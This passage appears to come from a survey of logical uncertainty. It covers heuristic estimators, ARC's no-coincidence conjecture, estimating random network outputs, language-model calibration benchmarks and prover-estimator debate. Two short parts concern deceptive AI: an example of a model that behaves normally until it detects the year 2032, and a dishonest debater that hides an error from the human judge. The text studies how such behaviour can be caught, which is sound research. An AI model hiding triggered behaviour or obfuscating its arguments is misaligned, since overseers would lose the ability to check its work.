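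$$T\,\max_a\ \min_{P\in M(a)}\mathbb E_P[r]\;-\;\mathbb E\Big[\sum_{t\leq T}r_t\Big],$$

where $M(a)$ is the set for action $a$. The adversarial offer fits a model in which $a_0$ pays 50 cents and $a_1$ may pay anything up to a dollar. The guaranteed payoff is 50 cents, and a deterministic agent can earn that.

For some families of models, Appel and Kosoy prove that regret over $T$ rounds grows roughly like $\sqrt T$, so the average shortfall per round shrinks like $1/\sqrt T$. An action can be a plan for an episode of several steps, so these results cover some delayed consequences. But the agent's list of models must include at least one that is true of the environment, even if it describes the environment only partially. Their algorithm, part of which imitates a prediction market, also isn't computationally efficient.

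In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built a small agent with beliefs of this kind. The agent chooses the action with the best worst-case expected payoff, and it found the optimal strategy in Newcomb's problem. It handles only problems with finitely many outcomes in which nothing carries over from one round to the next.

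In *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, Kosoy and Pathak (2026) give a polynomial-time algorithm for a special case where actions and outcomes are points in two balls and each model constrains the average outcome by linear equations. The algorithm's regret grows roughly like $\sqrt T$. They also show that several small generalisations of this case are NP-hard, so no polynomial-time algorithm can solve them unless P = NP.

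## Can a single computation have a correct estimate?

How probable is it that $2^{67}-1$ is prime, for someone who hasn't factored it? About 1 in 46 numbers of its size is prime, and about 1 in 23 odd numbers of its size. But it also has the form $2^p-1$ with $p$ prime, and 9 of the 18 smaller numbers of that form are prime, which suggests 1 in 2. (It isn't prime. It equals $193{,}707{,}721 \times 761{,}838{,}257{,}287$.)

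Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Every standard that judges probabilities along a sequence or over a population has this problem, because a statement belongs to many sequences and populations. Choosing the narrowest one doesn't help, because the narrowest list that contains $2^{67}-1$ has one member, and the frequency of primes in that list is 0.

Part of the reply is that correct forecasts along one list must converge, as Clara's and Dan's do. The same reasoning works for two lists. Suppose a tenth of the statements on one list are true and half of those on another, and both lists look random under every fast selection rule. Suppose also that fast programs can recognise the members of each list, that both lists run in the same order, and that they share infinitely many statements. The shared statements are then a fast selection from both lists, so a tenth of them would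 have to be true, and also half of them. This is impossible, so at least one of the lists doesn't look random.

Two lists that look random can therefore conflict on only finitely many statements. The statement about $2^{67}-1$ could be one of them, because we can put any single statement at the front of any list without changing a limit. Early frequencies are also a poor guide to later ones. For example, only 14 of the 168 primes $p$ below 1,000 make $2^p-1$ prime. Optimal estimators have the same problem, because someone has to choose their population.

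### Judging an estimate by its arguments

A number theorist would probably start not from a list but from the fact that every prime factor of $2^{67}-1$ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 134. None of the 32 primes below 134 can therefore divide it. Ruling them out one by one, as with the licence plate, multiplies the estimate of 1 in 46 by about 8.8, which gives 19%. This new estimate depends on which arguments the number theorist has considered.

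In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) try to turn this kind of reasoning into a formal standard. They wrote the paper at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which does theoretical research on AI safety. Their central notion is a heuristic estimator, an efficient program $G$ that takes a precisely defined quantity $X$ and a set $A$ of arguments and outputs an estimate $G(X\mid A)$.

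The heuristic estimator $G$ is modeled on a proof checker. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) adapts this comparison from a chapter of Eric Neyman's 2024 thesis. Neither program looks for arguments of its own. But a proof checker reports nothing until it receives a complete proof, while a heuristic estimator always gives its best estimate and may revise it when it receives another argument.

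Estimation relies mostly on one rule, the presumption of independence. If we have estimates for $X$ and $Y$ and no argument that connects them, we estimate the average of $XY$ as the product of the two estimates. Twin primes are the standard example. A number near 10,000 is prime with probability about 1 in 9.2. If we treat "$x$ is prime" and "$x+2$ is prime" as independent, we expect about 1.2 pairs of twin primes between 10,000 and 10,100. But if $x$ is an odd prime, $x+2$ is also odd, which makes it more likely to be prime. Together, all the known corrections of this kind raise the estimate by about 30%, to 1.6 pairs. There are actually four pairs, which would happen by chance about 7% of the time.

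The same rule gives probability 1 to there being infinitely many twin primes. It also gives probability 1 to there being infinitely many primes $x$ for which $x+1$ is prime, until we notice that one of the two numbers is always even. So these probabilities account for chance but not for the possibility that we have overlooked an argument. Christiano and colleagues accept this and don't ask for calibrated estimates.

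### A circuit with a shared input

Circuits show the problem without any number theory. Toss a fair coin for each of three bits $x$, $y$ and $z$, and ask how often

$$(x \text{ or } y)\ \text{ and }\ (\text{not-}x \text{ or } z)$$

is true. Each bracket is true three quarters of the time, so the presumption of independence gives $\tfrac34\times\tfrac34=\tfrac{9}{16}$.

Suppose somebody points out that $x$ appears in both brackets. If $x$ is 1, the first bracket is true and the second is true only when $z$ is 1. If $x$ is 0, the second bracket is true and the first is true only when $y$ is 1. Either way, the chance that both are true is one half, so the argument corrects the estimate from $\tfrac9{16}$ to $\tfrac12$, which is exact.

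A program can apply the presumption to each gate of a large circuit in turn, but the errors can be substantial. In an example from Christiano and colleagues, two gates share an input, and the method gives 30/64 when the right answer is 16/64. Keeping track of every pair of gates helps, but some dependencies appear only among three or more gates. Consider two random bits and a third that is 1 only when the first two differ. Any two of these bits are independent, so the obvious estimate of the probability that all three are 1 is $\tfrac18$, but they are never all 1. Christiano and colleagues regard generalising the presumption to such partial information as the main difficulty in formalising heuristic arguments.

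### What should an estimator satisfy?

They propose six requirements:

- The estimate of a constant is that constant.
- Estimates are linear, so $G(aX+bY\mid A)=a\,G(X\mid A)+b\,G(Y\mid A)$.
- For any proof that $X\geq0$, there is an argument that keeps the estimate of $X$ from being negative, whatever other arguments $G$ receives.
- An irrelevant argument changes nothing.
- Repeating or reordering the arguments changes nothing.
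- If no argument in $A$ gives a reason to think that $X$ and $Y$ are related, then $G(XY\mid A)=G(X\mid A)\,G(Y\mid A)$.

The fourth and sixth are still informal, because nobody has defined "irrelevant" or "a reason to think". Christiano and colleagues know of no estimator that satisfies all six.

An estimator can easily satisfy some of these properties at the expense of others. One simple estimator accepts proofs that $X$ lies between two bounds and outputs the midpoint. Let $a$ and $b$ be bits about which we can prove nothing useful. The products $ab$, $a(1-b)$, $(1-a)b$ and $(1-a)(1-b)$ each lie between 0 and 1, so each gets an estimate of one half, and the four estimates add up to 2. But exactly one of the products is 1, so their sum is provably 1. This estimator therefore respects proofs but isn't linear. A better one takes advice on which correlations in a circuit to track. It can handle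 many good arguments, but it often outputs "probabilities" below 0 or above 1.

A selective choice of arguments can also mislead the estimator. Suppose $X$ is the sum of a hundred numbers, fifty of them $+1$ and fifty $-1$, and that without any arguments $G$ gives each an estimate of 0. An advocate then supplies proofs only for the fifty numbers that are $+1$. Respect for proofs forces the estimates of those numbers up to 1. If the proofs are irrelevant to the other numbers, their estimates stay at 0, and by linearity the estimate of $X$ is 50, while the true sum is 0. No estimator that meets these requirements can avoid this error, even though every argument it received was valid.

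Christiano and colleagues therefore ask only that a convincing heuristic argument should have a formal version that keeps the estimate about the same whatever other arguments anyone adds. This is weaker than requiring each new argument to improve the estimate. The condition seems reasonable for the number of twin primes below $2^{256}$. Someone could list real twin primes for years without noticeably changing the estimate, and an argument that did change it would be a major discovery in number theory. Since a programmer could satisfy the condition for any fixed set of examples by hard-coding the answers, Christiano and colleagues proposed testing estimators on a large private collection.

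### Errors nobody can predict from the arguments

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues also require that an estimator be unable to predict its own errors. Let $Y$ be the sum of the sixth decimal digits of $\sqrt{101},\sqrt{102},\dots,\sqrt{120}$. Before any digits are computed, the natural estimate is $20\times4.5=90$. The sixth decimal digit of $\sqrt{101}$ is 5, which raises the estimate to 90.5, and that of $\sqrt{102}$ is 4, which lowers it back to 90. After all twenty digits are computed, the estimate equals the exact answer, 78.

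The estimate fell by 12, but nobody could have foreseen that from the starting point. If they could, 90 would have been the wrong place to start. Stated formally, for any set of arguments $A$ and any smaller set $B$ contained in it,

$$G\big(G(Y\mid A)\mid B\big)=G(Y\mid B).$$

A further condition rules out errors that correlate with other estimates. For any quantity $X$, and any $B$ and $C$ contained in $A$,

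$$G\big((Y-G(Y\mid A))\cdot G(X\mid B)\mid C\big)=0.$$

If this failed, adding some multiple of the estimate of $X$ would improve the estimate of $Y$.

It is hard to tell whether a given program has these properties, because they concern its estimates of its own output. A programmer could also satisfy the first equation just by adding a special rule for expressions that contain $G$. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues therefore try a version that someone can check from outside. Draw $Y$ from a known distribution over expressions, and choose a few simple predictors $X$. An estimator $f$ is accurate for a predictor if

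$$\mathbb{E}\big[(Y-f(Y))\,X\big]=0.$$

This is essentially Kosoy and Appel's gambling condition, with the chosen predictors as the gamblers. It also requires somebody to choose a population, so the reference class problem returns.

A fast program may not be able to do even this. One of their test problems is to estimate the average product of several correlated normal variables. They show that computing an accurate linear estimator for it is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions of any puzzle whose solutions are easy to check. They conjecture that other accurate estimators are also intractable, but find that approximate accuracy is achievable under some assumptions about the predictors.

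### When does a coincidence need a reason?

If we treat quantities as independent whenever we know of no connection between them, we need grounds for thinking that connections can be found. The mathematician Timothy Gowers has suggested a principle that would provide those grounds: if an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it. If 3 made up 11% of the digits of π instead of 10%, Gowers would expect there to be an explanation, though perhaps not a proof.

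The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025) turns this into a conjecture about reversible circuits, which never send two inputs to the same output. Take a circuit with $3n$ input bits and $3n$ output bits. The coincidence is that no input ending in $n$ zeros produces an output ending in $n$ zeros. There are $2^{2n}$ such inputs, and if the circuit behaved like a random rearrangement of all strings, each would produce such an output with probability $2^{-n}$. The chance that none does is about

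$$(1-2^{-n})^{2^{2n}}\approx e^{-2^n}.$$

For $n=10$, that is about 1 in $10^{445}$. Some circuits have the property for an obvious reason. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns final zeros into final ones.

The conjecture is that there is a polynomial-time checker that takes a circuit and an explanation of polynomial length. For every circuit with the property, the checker accepts at least one explanation, and for 99% of random circuits it rejects all of them. Replacing 99% with 100% would make the conjecture equivalent to NP = coNP. Most complexity theorists doubt that NP = coNP, which would mean that every unsolvable logic puzzle has a short proof that it has no solution.

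The remaining 1% allows for explanations that aren't proofs. Suppose a circuit leaves its first $n$ bits alone and scrambles the other $2n$ with no visible pattern. It has the property with a probability of about $1/e$, or 37%. The checker has to accept the circuits of this kind that have the property, and the only explanation available may be that they leave the first $n$ bits alone. That is also true of the ones that lack the property, so the checker will probably accept some of those too.

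To decide when a coincidence is outrageous enough to need an explanation, Jacob Hilton, also at ARC, proposes counting the bits needed to describe it. Ten bits can distinguish about a thousand possibilities, and if each has a 1% probability, about ten will occur by chance. Hilton would expect an explanation only for an excess over that number. Neyman reports that in experiments with small reversible circuits, those generated to have the property had a structure that made the reason obvious at a glance. This evidence is encouraging but weak, since hidden structure would be easier to miss in large circuits.

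Read in reverse, the conjecture resembles the definitions of randomness for a bounded reasoner, except that a computation counts as random if it has no short explanation, rather than if it passes every fast test. However, an explanation can exist even if no one can find it. The program and seed of a cryptographic generator are a very short explanation of its output, but anyone who can't recover the seed should still assign 50% probability to each value of the next bit. The no-coincidence principle doesn't include a rule for when a bounded reasoner should stop looking for an explanation.

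### Deduction against sampling

ARC's recent work applies these ideas to estimating a program's average output over all its inputs. The usual method is to run the program on a random sample of inputs, which requires no understanding of how it works. *Competing with sampling*, a November 2025 post, conjectures that an estimator that reasons from the program's structure can always do at least as well as sampling in the same time, if it is given a suitable explanation roughly no longer than the program.

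A rough argument might give an average output of 50% for a circuit with 100 input bits when the true average is 49%. Testing about 10,000 random inputs would reveal the difference. One possible explanation is that some gates share inputs, like the two brackets above. Another is that only the first ten bits affect the output, which leaves 1,024 cases to check. A circuit that outputs 1 on 502 of them has an average of 49% purely by chance. The explanation then needs to include only the fact that the other bits don't matter, and the estimator can run the 1,024 cases itself.

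The estimator may not generalise from the cases it has run. Suppose an argument gives an average of 0 for a program with $n$ input bits, but a hundred random runs all output 1. A statistician would put the average near 1. ARC's estimator should give $100/2^n$, because it has no argument that those hundred inputs resemble the rest. This is a very poor belief about the program, and a gambler who had seen the same runs would win a lot of money betting against it. ARC replies that a program that always outputs 1 must do so for some reason, and that the estimator should receive the explanation. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) admits that ARC has no clear definition of the "mechanistic" estimators it wants.

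Christiano and colleagues had noted the opposite weakness in logical inductors. A logical inductor wouldn't automatically change the probability it assigns to the twin prime conjecture when given the heuristic argument for it, although it would eventually learn to give such arguments weight if their predictions kept being accurate. People who rely on the presumption of independence are in much the same position, because their grounds for trusting it are partly inductive.

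### Random networks

The best results so far concern neural networks with random weights. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) study networks in which each layer multiplies a list of $n$ numbers by an $n\times n$ table of weights and, in the main experiments, then replaces negative results with zero. Given the weights of a particular network, the task is to estimate its average output when the inputs are independent draws from a normal distribution.

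For the first layer, this can be done exactly. A weighted sum of normal variables is normal, and if it has mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$, replacing its negative values with zero gives it a mean of $\sigma/\sqrt{2\pi}$, or about $0.4\sigma$. In the next layer the inputs are no longer normal, but each sum combines many weakly related terms, so it is nearly normal. The algorithm summarizes each layer by its cumulants. First-order cumulants are the means, second-order cumulants are the variances and covariances, and higher-order cumulants measure how far the values depart from a joint normal distribution. The algorithm computes each layer's cumulants up to some order $K$ from those of the layer before, and treats most of the rest as zero. This extends the presumption of independence to larger groups of variables.

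For a fixed number of layers, the mean squared error falls like $1/n^K$ as the network's width $n$ grows. Wu and colleagues prove that their fastest version reaches a mean squared error of order $\varepsilon^2$ in $O(n/\varepsilon^2)$ steps, while sampling takes $O(n^2/\varepsilon^2)$. The proof applies only when $\varepsilon^2$ is at most of order $1/n^2$ and polynomials replace the step that removes negative values.

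They tested the method on networks with 4 to 256 units per layer, using about 17 billion samples for each network to find the true average. At width 256, the fastest versions beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and by a factor of 10 to 100 with four. With eight hidden layers, these versions did worse than sampling once $K$ reached 4. When they removed two adjustments that handle a unit's correlation with itself, the error no longer shrank as width increased.

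Sampling is weakest when the output of interest is rare. In *Low probability estimation*, a 2025 talk, Hilton gave the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. No sample of present-day inputs would reveal the problem. Wu and colleagues created rare events by making the network's last step output 1 only if a value exceeded 3. Using about as much computation as 5,695 samples, their method had a typical error of less than 30% for events with a probability of about 1 in 570,000. A sample of that size would almost always contain no such event and so give an estimate of 0. Their method outperformed sampling and three other methods for probabilities down to about 1 in 57 million.

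These estimates concern one particular network and use no list of similar networks, but the reference class problem remains because the guarantee is an average over randomly drawn weights. The theorem gives no guarantee for a network whose weights somebody has chosen or trained.

Depth is a problem even for networks with random weights. In May 2026, the Alignment Research Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* opened a contest for better algorithms and predicted that the best ones would avoid sampling entirely. The first prize round used networks 256 units wide and 32 layers deep, and the best entries tended to be variations of sampling, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026). The organisers then switched to networks 1,024 wide and 16 deep to give methods based on cumulants a better chance. The first round shows that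 the advantage over sampling is so far confined to wide, shallow networks. It doesn't refute the prediction, which concerned the best possible algorithms.

Explaining a trained network requires explaining whatever structure training has put into it. Such an explanation may be impossible to recover from the finished weights, since most cryptographers believe that one can scramble a program so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing beyond its inputs and outputs. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* therefore proposes recording structure as it forms during training, but concedes that ARC doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial example. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), ARC's executive director considers it very likely that good explanations exist for everything a computation does, but gives less than even odds that explaining an interesting behaviour is not much harder than finding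 it.

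## Do AI systems meet these standards?

To find out whether a language model's probabilities about computations are correct, we need to choose, before seeing how the model does, a stream of statements whose truth or falsity we can eventually learn. We also need a limit on the model's computing, such as a maximum length of reasoning and a ban on running code, and a class of tests. Each test selects statements using only their wording, the model's stated probabilities and earlier results. The model fails if any test selects a group whose average stated probability differs from the share of true statements by more than chance would explain.

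Detecting a bias takes many statements. If a model assigns 50% to each of $n$ statements and is right to do so, the gap between 50% and the share that are true is typically $0.5/\sqrt n$. For 400 statements that is 2.5 percentage points, so a gap of 5 points would look suspicious. But if we try a thousand rules for selecting statements, dozens of them will show a gap that large by luck. To keep the chance of any false alarm below 5%, we should ignore gaps smaller than about four times the typical one. Detecting a bias of 5 points then takes about 1,650 statements in the group a rule selects.

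Most studies of language models report a simpler measure, the expected calibration error. It is computed by sorting statements into bands by stated probability, finding the gap in each band between the stated probability and the fraction of statements that are true, and averaging these gaps. The bands are therefore the only tests, and Ann, who said 50% to every claim that a number is even, gets a perfect score.

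### Problems a model expected to solve

In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues asked OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, a field that studies curved shapes with differential equations. They asked for conjectures that the model thought it had at least a 50% chance of settling, with a probability for each. An audit found that 87 were clearly stated and still open on the day of the forecasts. Copies of the model then worked on these 87 for almost three weeks, with access to the web and calculation software. The average stated probability was 61.7%, but the model settled nine, or 10.3%. The proof checker Lean accepted all nine results, though some of the Lean proofs assume facts of geometry without proving them.

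| Stated probability | Problems | Average stated | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 4.8% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 5.3% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 17.6% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 37.5% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0% |

A gambler who sold the model a one-dollar ticket on each problem, priced at the model's stated probability, would have taken in $53.67 and paid out $9. The model's Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.351. Saying 50% every time would have scored 0.25, and saying 10% every time would have scored 0.093. The model's ranking of the problems was more useful than its probabilities, since it settled four of the 17 problems it rated at 75% or higher and five of the other 70.

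The model chose the problems itself, which may exaggerate its overconfidence. A forecaster who passes Dawid's test can choose problems by its own forecasts without becoming overconfident, because the test already allows for such selection. But if a forecaster's estimates contain a lot of random error, the highest ones in a large pool will mostly be overestimates. The model might be less overconfident on problems that somebody else picked.

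These are also probabilities that the model will succeed, not that the conjectures are true. A model could reasonably assign a 95% probability to a conjecture being true but only a 5% probability to proving it. Khaitan and colleagues also didn't fix a computing budget for each problem, although the standard requires one.

### Confidence in a finished proof

*TCSAlgBench* (2026) has 398 challenges in theoretical computer science. Models stated their confidence in each proof while writing it, and a separate verifier then accepted or rejected the proof. The table gives some of the results, with the calibration error as a root mean square.

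| Model and reasoning effort | Proofs accepted | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high | 12.1% | 11.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra high | 15.6% | 4.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum | 18.1% | 10.8% |
| GPT-5.5, high | 10.1% | 17.3% |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 10.8% | 19.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, high | 2.0% | 1.7% |

Claude Opus 4.8 has the lowest error, but a model could match that error by assigning every proof a probability of 2%, much as Ann says 50%. According to the benchmark's discussion, such low errors don't show that the model can recognise its few accepted proofs.

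The verifier may be wrong too. On another benchmark, *LemmaBench* (2026), human experts confirmed between 67% and 83% of the proofs that a model acting as judge had accepted. If a quarter of accepted proofs are wrong, a model that states its true chance of being right will look underconfident.

### Programs the model doesn't run

The closest evidence on program outputs concerns whether a program ever stops. In *LLMs versus the Halting Problem*, Sultan, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues (2026) asked five models to judge, by reading the code, whether each of 2,328 C programs from a 2025 software verification contest stops on every input. About two thirds of the programs do.

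Under the contest's rules, a correct "stops" earns 2 points and a wrong one costs 32, while "unknown" earns nothing. Answering "stops" therefore pays only if its probability $p$ satisfies

$$2p - 32(1-p) > 0,$$

or $p$ above about 94%. (For "doesn't stop" the figures are 1 and 16, which give the same threshold, provided that the model also supplies a valid proof.) To do well, a model has to know which of its answers are that reliable. Sultan and colleagues never asked for a probability. They drew ten answers to each question and recorded "unknown" unless all ten agreed.

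GPT-5 gave conflicting answers across its ten samples on 3% of the programs, and its score would have placed it second among the contest's specialised tools. Qwen3-32B, a weaker model, gave conflicting answers on 23%, and abstaining on those raised its score from 225 to 2,895. Agreement between samples is therefore evidence of correctness, but the level of agreement isn't the probability that an answer is correct, since a model can make the same mistake every time. The programs and their answers are also public, so some may have been in the models' training data.

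GPT-5 supplied a valid proof for only 41% of the programs it correctly identified as never stopping. This is not a fault under these standards, because their purpose is to judge beliefs held without proof.

### Training and longer reasoning

A language model that has only learned to predict text, called a base model, can be well calibrated even if no one aimed for calibration. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) asked a model each question many times and measured its confidence as the share of its responses that gave the most common answer. They tested models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters on four sets of questions. Base models that answered in a word or a sentence were reliably calibrated. Models trained further to follow instructions were not, and neither were base models that reasoned step by step before answering.

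Their explanation resembles the argument that Kosoy and Appel use for optimal estimators. Correcting a miscalibrated group of answers would reduce the model's prediction error, and training should already have found such an easy improvement. The argument works only if the model can estimate, before it starts to write, how likely it is to give each answer. It can't do this when the answer depends on a long calculation that it hasn't done yet, because it is then logically uncertain about its own output.

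Reinforcement learning that pays 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one adds another problem, which *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) sets out to fix. Guessing costs nothing under that reward, so the training encourages confident guesses. The remedy is to have the model state a confidence $q$ as well and to reward its accuracy. With a Brier penalty, for example, a model whose answer is right with probability $p$ expects

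$$p - \big[p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2\big].$$

The best choice is $q=p$, which yields $p^2$. Since $p^2$ rises with $p$, the model still does best by giving the answer most likely to be right, so in principle accuracy and calibration don't conflict. In practice, though, *RL-ARC* (2026) reports that training directly for calibration often makes a model's reasoning less accurate.

The effect of longer reasoning is less clear. In *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Flash judged how confident experts were in statements about the climate. Its overconfidence grew from 6 to 21.3 points as the limit on its reasoning rose from zero to 384 tokens (word fragments). *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) describes a similar effect, mainly in small models on questions designed to mislead, and presents it as an observation rather than a law.

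*Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) reports that calibration error rose by 7 points for OpenAI's o3-mini and 2 points for Claude, but only on questions that the model got wrong at every length of reasoning. Choosing questions this way uses the outcomes, which a selection rule may not do. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would look overconfident if judged only on the questions it got wrong. On the computer science proofs, which are closer to the present subject, GPT-5.6 Sol's error fell and then rose again with more effort.

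*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models are most overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on the easiest. These opposite errors can cancel in an overall score, so it matters whether anyone has checked calibration on subsets of the tasks.

### Searching for a biased subset

In *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026) built a predictor that estimates the probability that an answer from the model Qwen3-8B is correct, and calibrated it separately for each topic. For computer security answers given a probability of 70–80%, the average estimate was 76.1% and 74.7% of the answers were correct, so the predictor looks well calibrated in this range.

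They then split these answers by whether the model's written reasoning included several plausible answers. When it did, the predictor still gave an average probability of 75.6% that the answer was right, but only 50.0% were. For the rest, the average probability was 76.4%, and 90.6% were right. A gambler who noticed this feature could have sold tickets on the first group at a profit of about 26 cents each and bought tickets on the second at a profit of about 14 cents each.

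Fedorova and colleagues corrected such errors with a multicalibration algorithm of the kind described earlier. Adding groups based on the reasoning lowered the Brier score by 4.5% to 15.0% on four sets of general knowledge questions, compared with using topics alone. The algorithm selects which groups to correct, but only from groups defined by features that people thought of in advance, such as whether the reasoning revises an earlier claim.

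Nobody seems to have run such a search on probabilities for mathematical statements or program outputs. Khaitan and colleagues' 87 problems are far too few for it. A program could generate millions of questions, such as questions about digits far into a number's expansion or the outputs of random programs, and a fast computer could work out the answers afterwards.

### Contradictions as arbitrage

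Another kind of test doesn't require knowing the correct answers. Suppose a model gives a probability of 60% to both a statement and its negation. A common way to score forecasts is to add up the logarithms of the probabilities given to what happened. Whether the statement is true or false, the model's total is $\ln 0.6+\ln 0.4\approx-1.427$. Giving 50% to each would have scored $2\ln 0.5\approx-1.386$, a guaranteed gain of about 0.04. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) uses guaranteed gains of this kind to measure contradictions, and describes an algorithm, ArbitrageForecaster, that replaces a model's forecasts with the improved ones.

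This method applies a list of separate checks. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, instead find the best combination of bets against a whole set of forecasts at once. For example, a model gave a stock return a 40.00% chance of landing in one range, 38.33% for the adjacent range, and 81.67% for the two combined. If each range has a ticket that pays $1 when the return lands in it, buying the tickets for the two parts and selling the ticket for the combined range at the model's prices earns 3.3 cents whatever the stock does, or 1.1 cents per ticket traded.

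They put 365,100 questions to 15 models. The guaranteed profit averaged 0.2 cents per dollar for GPT-OSS-120B and 19.9 cents for Mistral Small 3.2, although all 15 models had Brier scores between 0.197 and 0.216. Questions that linked two stocks or several days led to more contradictions, and irrelevant details in the prompt could multiply the profit by ten. Similarly, *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026) reports that models gave the logically easier of two questions the lower confidence 31% of the time. Common methods for improving calibration left such violations unchanged.

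When the test is applied to mathematics, the arbitrageur must work within a time limit, as a logical inductor's traders do, because otherwise only a logically omniscient system could pass the test. An arbitrageur can quickly see how two neighbouring ranges relate to their union, so the models that got this relation wrong fail under any reasonable limit. A mathematical version of the test could ask separately for the probability of each possible value of a remote digit of π and check that the ten probabilities add up to 100%.

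Like Hacking's weaker form of coherence, such a test detects only contradictions, so it would miss a baseless preference for one digit. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) proposes training models with a limited form of the Dutch book argument. This training would have the same limitation unless it also checked the models' beliefs against correct answers.

### Can the conjectures settled in 2026 serve as a record?

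AI systems settled many open questions in 2026, but the famous cases are too few to score what people or models had believed beforehand. Of the four described earlier, three were resolved as specialists expected (the Riemann hypothesis, L = BPL and VP ≠ VNP) and one, the exponential time hypothesis, was not. A forecaster who had given each expected outcome 95% had a 17% chance of exactly one miss, and one who had given each 75% had a 42% chance. This favours the second forecaster by only about 2.5 to 1, and the four are not a random sample of conjectures.

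*OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026) tested language models on a larger collection of 492 open conjectures from an encyclopedia of integer sequences, all written in Lean. The models settled 147 of them with a budget of 50 dollars per attempt. The test had a fixed list of conjectures, a stated budget and machine-checked answers, and lacked only probabilities stated before the attempts.

It may still be possible to collect probabilities today from a model that hasn't seen the answers, as long as its training ended before they appeared and it has no access to the web. For the same reason, Andrews and Sarkar chose stock returns from after the release of GPT-OSS-120B.

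The unsettled conjectures are a harder problem. Suppose a model had assigned each of the 492 conjectures an 80% probability of being true, and 88 of the 147 settled ones, or 60%, turned out to be true. The model may have been overconfident, or false conjectures may just be easier to settle, since one counterexample is enough. The share of true conjectures on the whole list could be anything from 18% to 88%, depending on the other 345. For the same reason, Garrabrant and colleagues' Benford algorithm stops counting at the first sentence it can't settle. Sampling conjectures at random, as in *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026), removes the bias towards famous successes but not the bias towards conjectures that are easier to settle.

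### When the checker is weaker

In the cases above, somebody could eventually look up the answer. For the hardest questions, the AI system may be the only one able to find the answer, and a person has to judge its work. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as one way to do this. One AI system breaks its claim into smaller claims, an opponent picks the one that looks wrong, and they repeat this until they reach a claim that a person can judge.

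A dishonest debater can exploit this by hiding the error where nobody can find it. Suppose $x$ is the product of two large primes and the debater claims that $x$ is prime. The debater divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. Fast tests show that $x$ is not prime, so the opponent knows that one of the ten claims is false, but it would have to factor $x$ to say which.

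Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, let the opponent answer with probabilities instead. The first system, the prover, answers the question, and the second, the estimator, states a probability. Each round then works like a bet:

- The prover buys or sells one ticket on the current claim at the estimator's price, or declines to bet.
- The prover splits the claim into $q$ subclaims, and the estimator gives a joint probability distribution over their answers.
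- A random draw from that distribution decides what the ticket is worth.
- The prover picks one subclaim to continue with, and the estimator's probability for it becomes the next price.

In the last round, a person's judgment decides what the ticket is worth. The stakes grow by a factor $\rho$ each round. The prover also gets a small prize at the start if a random draw from the estimator's first probability matches its answer. An estimator whose probabilities for a claim and its subclaims are inconsistent loses money to a prover who notices, much as in the arbitrage tests.

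The estimator can assign each of the ten ranges a 10% chance of containing the smaller factor. If the prover can't tell the ranges apart either, its bets on them break even on average. The estimator therefore only has to give probabilities that the prover can't distinguish from the truth, and it can do this without finding the error. This requirement is outcome indistinguishability with the prover as the distinguisher.

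### What the theorem guarantees

Let $d$ be the number of levels. If an honest prover can answer every subclaim and its arguments are stable (explained below), it can expect a payoff of at least

$$\frac{1}{\rho^{d+1}}$$

whatever the estimator does, except on a small share of questions. On the other side, for every prover $A$ there is an estimator, not too much larger than $A$, that holds the prover's average payoff to

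$$\frac{\Pr[A\text{ is right}]}{\rho^{d+1}}+\eta.$$

The estimator's size grows as $1/\eta^2$. A prover that is often wrong therefore earns less than an honest one could, and training that reaches an equilibrium should produce a prover that is nearly always right. With $\rho=2$ and $d=5$, an honest prover earns 1/64, while one that is right 80% of the time earns at most $1/80 + \eta$.

An argument is $\rho$-stable if, whenever each subclaim is answered wrongly with probability at most $\varepsilon$, the claim comes out wrong with probability at most $\rho\varepsilon$, however the errors coincide. A small $\rho$ therefore keeps small errors in the subclaims from adding up to a large error in the claim. Suppose a claim is true if most studies support it, and two thirds do. To overturn it, the answers about a quarter of the supporting studies must be wrong at once, so $\rho=4$, no matter how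 many studies there are. If a claim needs all of its $q$ subclaims to be true, one wrong answer is enough to overturn it, so $\rho=q$.

The protocol rejects a true claim if the prover knows only a fragile argument for it. Mathematical proofs are fragile in this sense, since one false step ruins them. The protocol therefore helps least with the statements that logical uncertainty is mostly about. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using Lean for the mathematical parts of an argument and debate for the parts that rest on uncertain evidence.

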